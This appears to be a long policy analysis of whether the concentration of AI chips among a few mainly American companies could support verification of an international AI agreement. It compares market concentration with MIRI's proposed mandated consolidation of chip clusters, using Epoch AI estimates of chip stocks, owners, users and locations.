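# Can the concentration of AI chips in a few companies serve to verify an international AI agreement?

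## AI chips, their owners and the verification of agreements

An international AI agreement would commit states to limits on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction build or use the most capable AI systems. States would be reluctant to accept such limits without a way to check that others comply. Many verification proposals start with AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, because chips are physical objects that someone has to buy, house and power. A few American companies own most of these chips. The question is how much this concentration could help verify an agreement.

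### What AI chips are and how companies arrange them

The computation inside an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. That work splits into many small pieces, and an AI chip performs a great many of them at once, where an ordinary processor does fewer things in sequence. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known AI chips; Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend series are others. One chip is expensive and hungry for power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the release price of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, at $34,000, and the draw of a single chip at full load at around 1,000 watts. (Epoch AI is a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, and most public estimates of the world's chip stock come from it.)

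Developers need so many chips because training, the stage in which they adjust a model's internal numbers by running data through it, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, about half the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, one chip would need a little over 3,000 years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. With no lost time, ten thousand chips would take about four months, and a hundred thousand would take under two weeks. Real runs take longer because chips break down and sit idle while waiting for one another.

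*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that 40 percent of the growth in training compute (computing power) comes from using more chips, about 33 percent from longer training runs and about 27 percent from better chips. Developers also need chips for experiments and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. According to Epoch AI, frontier projects, those developing the most capable AI, require tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips.

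Chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, and servers sit in racks. Nvidia's NVL72, a newer design, links 72 GPUs in a single rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. Fast network cables join racks into a cluster, which can work on one job. A data center is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling. With these overheads, a whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a site with 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each would need about 200 megawatts. The biggest projects need far more. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion.

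### The size of the world stock

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very informative, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e. In Epoch AI's published shipment estimates, a Huawei Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e, and Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, only 0.15.

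The unit's limits would affect any agreement written in it. It uses speeds from specification sheets, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with neighboring chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold while raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The database covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It counts chips delivered to buyers, including some that are not yet in a data center. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

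In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e, a count that stopped partway through the last quarter of 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

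The computing power that chip designers sell each quarter has grown fast, though the rate depends on the period. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. This later estimate leaves out the surge of 2023, when growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025.

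These numbers allow a rough estimate of today's stock. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million were added that year. If additions grow 2.5 times a year, about 33 million more will arrive in 2026, bringing the total to somewhat above 50 million by the end of December. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd largest sites represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, as of July 2026. That implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with the roughly 33 million that the growth rates predict for midyear. The higher figure is unreliable because some of those sites are still under construction. On either estimate, the stock has more than doubled within a year. Two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so a one-time count by inspectors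 would soon cover only a minority of the stock.

### Owners and users

Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data center operations. In the United States the term covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates together own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, renting computing power to other companies. A neocloud is a smaller, newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips; CoreWeave is the usual example.

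The company that owns a chip is therefore often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, get almost all their compute from other companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. An owner can say how many chips it has and which customer has rented them, but it is harder for the owner to know what the customer is computing.

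Here, "concentration" means the share of chips that a few owners hold as a result of the market, with no duty to keep them. "Consolidation" means a legal duty to gather chips into declared and monitored sites, which several treaty proposals would impose.

### Verification, detection and breakout

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. It usually begins with a declaration. Under an agreement about AI chips, each state would report the chips on its territory or under its control as its declared stock. Any chips it held but failed to report would be its undeclared stock. Nuclear inspectors check declarations for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, which inspectors can test by visiting the listed sites. Completeness, which means that nothing has been left out, is harder to establish because inspectors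 have to look in places the declaration does not mention.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, divides the task similarly, but its categories refer to uses of chips, while the terms above refer to the chips themselves. Verifiers would first confirm that declared uses comply with the rules, meaning that a developer trained its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties. They would then confirm that no undeclared uses exist, which includes accounting for all the computing time in known data centers and ruling out hidden data centers and large, scattered collections of chips. A state could therefore cheat by running something unreported on chips it has declared, and an accurate count of chips would not expose this. The paper covers only large-scale use, by which it means thousands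 of AI chips running for multiple months.

No verification system detects every violation immediately, so its designers compare breakout time with detection time. Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts to violate an agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. Detection time is how long the other parties take to notice the violation. An agreement can work if detection comes before breakout and leaves the other parties enough time to respond.

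The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this logic. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The American government estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day and could expect to notice an attempt to make weapons-grade uranium there within weeks, which would have left the other parties most of a year to act. A secret plant would have escaped those visits, so inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium supply and its production of centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

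Under an AI agreement, breakout time would depend heavily on how many chips the violator could bring together, since the same training takes less time with more chips. Detection time would depend on where those chips were and who could see them.

### Why compute is the usual candidate

It is hard to verify an agreement by inspecting AI models directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by an independent panel of scientists, points out that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for their own developers, and that methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to satisfy an outside party. The alternative is to monitor the inputs to AI development, chiefly data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, so CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University research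 center, argued that governments wanting to control the spread of AI would have to focus on hardware.

The UN brief gives five reasons for choosing compute:

- It is necessary. The computing power that goes into training frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale development needs large physical facilities.
- It is excludable: someone can withhold a chip, or take it away, in a way that nobody can take back a published algorithm.
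- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.
- It is concentrated. Few companies have the resources to develop frontier AI, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

The second reason already has some practical support. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and other public records to track 13 large American sites without any right of inspection. These sites held about 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, about 15 percent of the world stock at the time.

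The fifth reason treats several kinds of concentration as one. Chip manufacture is concentrated in TSMC, frontier development in a few laboratories, and ownership of the installed chips in the hyperscalers. The argument being tested relies on concentrated ownership. An agreement could use any of the three, but they give access to different information, because a manufacturer knows what it shipped, while an owner knows what it still has and where.

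The brief is more cautious about how far checks on compute could go. It says that parties could verify the amount and location of computing resources now or in the near future. For hardware mechanisms that would show a rival state what the chips are doing, it reports expert opinion ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also warns that a developer could avoid some checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues raise the further problem that a rule parties can verify, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, may still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to address. This problem would remain even if compute could be measured perfectly.

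Under one scheme in the UN brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company supplying the chips would confirm that it had done so before granting access. The brief compares this to banks checking their customers' identities and airlines checking passenger lists. Such a scheme would have to enlist fewer companies if there were fewer suppliers.

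### The argument in four premises

From here it is a short step to the thought that the market has already done much of what a treaty would otherwise have to arrange. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A few companies hold most of the world's AI chips.
2. This concentration already does most of what mandated consolidation would do.
3. Governments, including rival ones, can count the stock through these companies.
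4. What lies outside the companies is too small or too visible to allow a breakout.

If all four are true, negotiators could leave the chips where they are and base verification on the records and premises of a few firms. Moving the chips would be slow and expensive, and their owners would resist it.

The first premise can be tested by measurement, and whether it is true can change with the market. The second premise compares a commercial outcome with a legal duty, so it depends on the duty's purpose. That purpose might be to reduce the number of places to inspect, or to prevent owners from moving or selling chips unnoticed. A market might serve the first purpose much better than the second.

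The third premise contains two claims: that a government can learn what chips its own companies own, and the much more ambitious one that a rival government can believe the account. A government can compel companies under its own law to hand over information, as Washington could with Microsoft. A rival government, such as Beijing, has no such power, and it has reason to suspect that the companies and their home state might agree on a false account.

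The fourth premise concerns completeness. Percentages can mislead here because a violator needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the total that is. One percent of a stock of 50 million H100e is 500,000 H100e, equivalent to about 200,000 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips and within the range that frontier projects use. Whether it is harmless to leave that many chips unaccounted for depends on how many owners hold them and how soon anyone would notice if a state started to gather them.

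## How concentrated AI compute is

The first premise, that a few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, is true if "hold" means "own". But an owner may rent the building that houses its chips, and may rent the chips themselves to someone else, so an inspector cannot tell from a list of owners where the chips are or who is using them. Ownership of chips, control of the buildings and use of the chips are concentrated to very different degrees, and concentration is not changing in the same direction in all three.

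### Owner, building, user and state

At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site built up for OpenAI, one company owns the chips and another uses them. Oracle bought the chips, so Epoch AI counts them as Oracle's, at about 250,000 H100e by September 2025 and about 510,000 by March 2026. Oracle generally leases its data centers from other firms, and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, with little on land and buildings. OpenAI, Oracle's largest cloud customer, rents the chips and decides what to compute on them. The site is in the United States and both companies are American, so the United States has jurisdiction over all of it.

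Oracle knows how many chips it bought and where it installed them, while a landlord knows how much power a building draws and who goes in and out. Only OpenAI knows in detail what its training runs contain. The US government could question each of them, but only because everything in this example falls under American law. Oracle also rents AI chips to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If ByteDance rented them in a leased building in Southeast Asia, it would answer to the Chinese government, Oracle to the US government and the landlord to the host country's government.

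The developer using a data center can also change without any chips being sold or moved, as happened with one of the largest clusters in the world. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built that cluster, the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

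### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most, with 5 million H100e, and Meta had about 2.3 million. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 850,000, and xAI had about 550,000.

The compute outside the five companies is 29 percent of 20 million H100e, or 5.8 million, which is more than Google owned. It more than doubled during 2025, even though the five companies' share probably rose. The world stock tripled that year, so it was about 6.7 million H100e at the start. If between 29 and 37 percent of that was outside the five companies, it amounted to 1.9 to 2.5 million H100e. Verifying an agreement that covered every large cluster would therefore have required finding more compute outside these companies at the end of the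 year than at the beginning.

Epoch AI estimates these figures from outside the companies. It first estimates the total number of chips sold, using chip makers' revenue and estimated average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, this division relies mainly on the company's statements to investors. For most of the period since 2024, Nvidia has said that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. The group it describes varies. "Large cloud service providers" seems to exclude Meta, which has no cloud business, while "hyperscalers" includes it.

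Epoch AI relies on financial analysts to split that half among individual companies, and the analysts do not entirely agree. Bloomberg's analysts put Alphabet, Google's parent, slightly ahead of Amazon as a customer of Nvidia in August 2024, and clearly behind it in January 2025. Epoch AI checks the results against the companies' capital spending. Had Meta's share of Nvidia's sales stayed at 11 percent in 2025, the part of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13 percent.

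There is also a correction for price, because big customers get discounts and so receive more chips for their money. If hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of Nvidia's sales and pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, a dollar of theirs buys

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

times as many chips as the average dollar. With $h$ at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. The correction is small compared with the doubt about the shares themselves.

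Epoch AI accounts for that uncertainty with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and computes every company's holdings. The published figure is the median of the results, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more. Uncertainty about Nvidia's total chip sales widens both ranges, but if Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies own more.

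The estimate of the five companies' combined share is probably more reliable than the estimate for any one of them, because Nvidia reports roughly how much the group buys, and errors in dividing those purchases among the companies cancel out in the sum. Epoch AI also assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, which was reasonable for 2025.

Outsiders can estimate a company's stock of AI chips much more accurately when it publishes its GPU count and data-center capacity, as CoreWeave has. In a filing before its stock-market listing, CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It has since reported its capacity every quarter, reaching 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. From these figures and the power that each type of chip needs, Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's stock at 852,000 H100e, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000.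 As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The hyperscalers own far more chips but disclose less. They report total capital spending without saying how much of it goes to AI chips.

The ownership figures don't always show who legally owns the chips, which would matter to an inspector. Epoch AI assigns chips to the technology company most associated with them, without applying a strict legal test. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will have a similar ownership structure. Such arrangements may become more common. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, subject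 to final agreements. If investment vehicles legally own the chips, an international agreement that placed duties on "the owner" would have to define the owner as either the investors or the company running the machines.

Epoch AI's "Other" category accounts for roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, and nobody has published a full breakdown of it. Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. The rest belongs to businesses that buy their own chips, research institutions such as the American national laboratories, and companies like Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. Epoch AI groups all Chinese companies into a separate category, which excludes smuggled chips unless the database user chooses to include them.

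The ownership figures also include chips that are not yet running, because they are based on sales. The first buyer of a chip may be a server assembler that has yet to pass it on, and installation takes weeks or months more. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. Several million more were in factories, warehouses, trucks and unfinished data centers, so inspectors who visited only working data centers would have missed them.

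### Who uses the chips

Frontier developers use considerably less of the world's compute than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much the five developers with the most compute had for research, training and inference in December 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the frontier AI divisions of their parent companies, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

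| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centers |

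The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31 percent of all the compute sold by then, or between 38 and 51 percent of what was running, depending on how long installation took. A verifier who watched only these five developers would therefore have missed about half of the working chips, possibly more.

Much of the rest did work that an agreement on frontier AI would probably not restrict. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and smaller developers and scientific users rent chips too. But the same hardware can often do restricted work too. A verifier would have to establish that a cluster said to be ranking advertisements was doing so, and could not do this from ownership figures.

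The ranges in the table reflect what each company has disclosed. OpenAI has published that the data centers it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into H100e using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Some of the evidence for Anthropic is second-hand. OpenAI, a competitor, estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. But a total above a million H100e is plausible, because Anthropic is known to use about 500,000 at one Amazon campus in Indiana.

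DeepMind's range is the widest of the five in absolute terms, even though Google owns the chips DeepMind uses. Google divides its chips between DeepMind, other products and cloud customers, and it doesn't publish the split in enough detail. It has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes both work for outside customers and some running of DeepMind's own models. When OpenAI rents compute from Oracle, both companies have a record of the transaction, including a contract and a bill. When one firm both owns and uses the chips, there are fewer firms to question, but there is no second company's record.

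Renting can also involve more than two parties. Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so one company may own a chip, a second supply it and a third use it. Models also run on chips that their developers do not control. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, the model runs on Microsoft's chips. Epoch AI thinks that counting this kind of use might raise OpenAI's total compute by about a quarter.

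### Where the chips are and whose law applies

Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated by country than by company. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American, and by the estimates above they owned about 78 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025. The United States could use its own law to demand records from all seven companies.

Much less is known about where the chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI does not break its ownership figures down by country, and it notes that American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad. Location matters for verification because the right to enter a building normally comes from the country it is in. If an American company runs a data center in France, the US government can order the company to hand over records, but an inspector needs French permission to enter.

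The best-known attempt to map AI compute is an Oxford study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. They took a census of the big public clouds' "regions", which are groups of data centers that a cloud company offers to customers as a single location. They then sorted countries by the kind of GPUs, if any, that the regions there offered. "Compute North" countries hosted chips suited to developing advanced models, "Compute South" countries had chips more suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries had no public cloud GPUs.

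The study is good evidence of which governments have any AI chips of this kind on their territory, but poor evidence of how many they have, because it counts each region as one, whether the region has a few hundred GPUs or a hundred thousand. It also covers only public clouds, so it leaves out Meta's data centers and the Colossus sites, which were not part of any public cloud when the study appeared.

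Newer data measure capacity directly, but only for the biggest sites. Liang's count of July 2026 found that the United States dominates the 60-odd largest AI data centers, but no comparable public inventory shows where the other 73 percent of deployed compute is. Nvidia's sales give one hint. About 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States promote for their own national purposes, though companies own most of them. Nvidia said the customers were mainly based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore leave a noticeable share of new chips in countries that had not signed it.

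### Which way the market is moving

The 71 percent figure is now almost a year old, and more than half of today's stock of AI chips has been sold since. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership series because the data were not yet final. Nvidia's statements to investors about its customers are the best evidence for this year.

Nvidia had data-center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and all other customers for $47.5 billion, according to commentary by Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, cited in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Kress said that revenue from the second group had "nearly tripled year-over-year", while revenue from hyperscalers grew by 71 percent. In August, she had told investors that customers other than hyperscalers would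 make up roughly half of the data-center business (Fortune, 2026).

The tripling depends on which customers Nvidia counts as hyperscalers. The exact growth figure, 195 percent, implies that the second group spent about $16 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But a table that Nvidia published after the April 2026 quarter puts that spending at $20.9 billion, which would make the increase 2.3-fold. Nvidia seems to have moved some customers into the hyperscaler group since April. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes that group as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, without listing them. This leaves Nvidia free to reclassify customers, and the group may not be the same five companies that Epoch AI has in mind.

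The change also looks less like a steady trend in the April table. Customers outside the hyperscaler group accounted for 60 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2024. Their share fell to 41 percent in the quarter to October 2025, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the five companies increased their share up to the end of 2025. The other customers' share then recovered to 50 percent by April 2026. In the newer grouping, it slipped again this autumn, from 45.3 to 44.1 percent. The amount these customers buy has grown without much interruption.

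Nvidia's sales make new compute look more dispersed than it is, because they leave out the chips that two of its biggest customers make for themselves, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies own about 60 percent of all Nvidia compute, compared with their 71 percent of total AI compute. A hypothetical example with round numbers shows how these in-house chips raise the five companies' share. Suppose that of every 100 units of compute, Nvidia makes 65, Google and Amazon make 30 for their own use, and other designers make 5. The five companies would own 39 of Nvidia's units (60 percent of 65) plus the 30 that Google and Amazon make, or 69 percent of the total.

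Concentrated ownership looks unlikely to collapse within a year or two. Hyperscalers accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter. At that rate, the five would receive about 66 percent of new units, so even if the stock more than doubled in a year, their overall share would fall by only two or three percentage points. Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure of chip sales because it includes networking equipment, which made up about a fifth of the data-center total in the April quarter.

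A lack of money may also hold back the smaller buyers. According to Tunguz, Nvidia has committed $102 billion to leasing cloud and data-center capacity, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds, which helps those companies finance their purchases. Kress has said that this support will be "disciplined & selective". Tighter terms would probably slow the neoclouds first, because they lack the hyperscalers' cash flow. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, three times the rate at the start of 2025.

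Use of AI chips is probably becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the world's total, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their supply quadruples each year while the total triples. They would then have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI calls this projection naïve, and it might be impossible to build enough chips to sustain such growth. But even part of this shift would matter for verification, because two companies would be doing a larger share of the world's computing.

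Those two companies are also beginning to own chips. Anthropic says in its filing for a stock-market listing, which Klein quotes, that it wants to depend less on cloud companies. It now buys some computing equipment directly and runs it in data centers that others lease and operate for it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 and that OpenAI is also interested in investing in its own compute. Once Google's TPUs go to outside buyers, Epoch AI can no longer count them all as Google's, and it has said it will revisit that assumption.

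A government counting chips through their owners would then have to add Anthropic and OpenAI to its list, which would still be short. The larger effect would be on checking what developers report. A cloud company that rents out chips can report how many a developer is using and for how long, independently of the developer. Where Anthropic owns the chips, that independent report would have to come from whoever runs the data center.

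## How market concentration differs from mandated consolidation

The companies that own most AI chips could move, sell or scrap them without breaking any promise to a foreign government. Mandated consolidation would end that freedom. The second premise is that the market has already done most of what such a mandate would do, so testing that premise requires knowing what the mandate would include.

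Few proposals would require chips to be consolidated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors and seven would keep a register of chip locations, but only one would gather chips into monitored facilities. That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like current methods.

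### What MIRI's proposal requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and assigns inspection to a new international agency. Both drafts cover consolidation in Article V.

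The duties apply to every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100e. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. A single NVL72 rack is far above the limit. Within 120 days, each state must find all of these clusters, place them in facilities it has declared, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers, serial numbers and connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

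States must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within their own borders. The 2025 agreement paper would require the coalition's technical body to approve the move, while the earlier draft only guarantees inspectors a chance to watch. A broken chip counts as working until its destruction is certified, because otherwise a state could report chips as broken and repair them in secret.

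Mandated consolidation would leave most of the biggest data centers where they are and in private hands. Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could stay in place once they had cameras, tamper-evident seals and other security equipment. Their chips would have to move only if the site proved impossible to secure. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The paper sets no general rule for sites between those sizes. It suggests that the American government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

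The notes to Article V also offer a staged alternative. States would declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. An appendix to the agreement paper has a different timetable, which starts with everything above 10,000 H100e on the first day and allows two years for the smallest clusters. This timetable is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

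### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. If a training run needs $C$ operations, and a cluster has $N$ chips that each perform $p$ operations a second at full speed and achieve a fraction $u$ of it in practice, the run takes

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

An H100 performs just under $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. With 16 of them at 50 percent utilization, $10^{22}$ operations take 7.3 days and $10^{24}$ take two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could thus reach the reporting level within about a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted running to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues make the same calculation for larger clusters, and their staged timetable puts the fastest ones first:

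| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to $10^{22}$ operations | Time to $10^{24}$ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Practical considerations also influenced the choice of limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would catch more potential violations but would require finding smaller clusters.

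One objection is that the limit of 16 H100s is far too low and could be four times higher with little risk. If the largest training runs take about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match one, at 50 percent utilization and the slower 16-bit speed. Even if better algorithms cut the work tenfold, 64 chips would still need about 50 years.

The two calculations differ mainly in what the agreement is meant to prevent. The objection is based on the time needed to match today's frontier, while MIRI calculates the time needed to reach the threshold of a ban, which is 500 times lower. MIRI defends the ban by arguing that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and that developers can only measure a model's abilities after training it. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls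 about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations in three years would achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ today. But the ban is much stricter than existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at $10^{26}$, but neither forbids training above those levels.

MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) nonetheless tightens the cluster definition by adding a limit on the chips' total memory, because an evader could otherwise spread a training run over many small sites.

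The limit affects how much work consolidation would involve. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two other proposals would start licensing at $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second. The lower limit corresponds to 50 to 100 H100s and the higher one to 500 to 1,000, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. An agreement with the higher limit could ignore most of the clusters that MIRI would move, so market concentration would be a better substitute for consolidation.

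### What concentration supplies

Consolidation has several functions, and market concentration performs some of them much better than others.

| Function | MIRI's proposal | Does the market supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners | Does not require it | Yes |
| Few sites | States must merge sites if there are too many to monitor | In part |
| Known sites | States declare every site with a cluster above 16 H100e | In part, mostly large sites |
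| Declared contents | States register the chips and update the list every 90 days | No |
| Bar on moving chips | States give 14 days' notice of every transfer | No |
| Access for inspectors | Inspectors verify chip use on site | No |
| Separation of AI from other computing | States aim for it | No |
| Ability to switch off or destroy | Inspectors can require and verify a shutdown, and states may use force as a last resort | In part |

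Market concentration is most effective at limiting the number of owners, which the proposal doesn't require. Having few owners is still useful, because a government can impose duties on a few large companies more easily than on thousands of small ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance of frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. But inspectors would still have many sites to visit if those companies spread their chips across many buildings.

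Koopmanschap and Barten show that public data identify the owners of far more chips than the facilities that house them. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, or 78 percent, to named owners, but had identified the facilities for only 15 percent. The search covered only large, visible facilities, and Liang's later figure of 27 percent suggests that more can be found. The owners know where all their facilities are, and a reporting law would require them to disclose the addresses. Concentration would make such a law cheaper to enforce because it would cover fewer companies, but governments would still have to enact it.

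Large owners also keep inventories of what their sites contain for their own purposes, but most publish little, and they have no obligation to show the inventories to a foreign government. A voluntary disclosure would also go out of date quickly, because at the growth rate estimated for 2026, the world adds about 8 million H100e every 90 days, more than any one company owned at the end of 2025.

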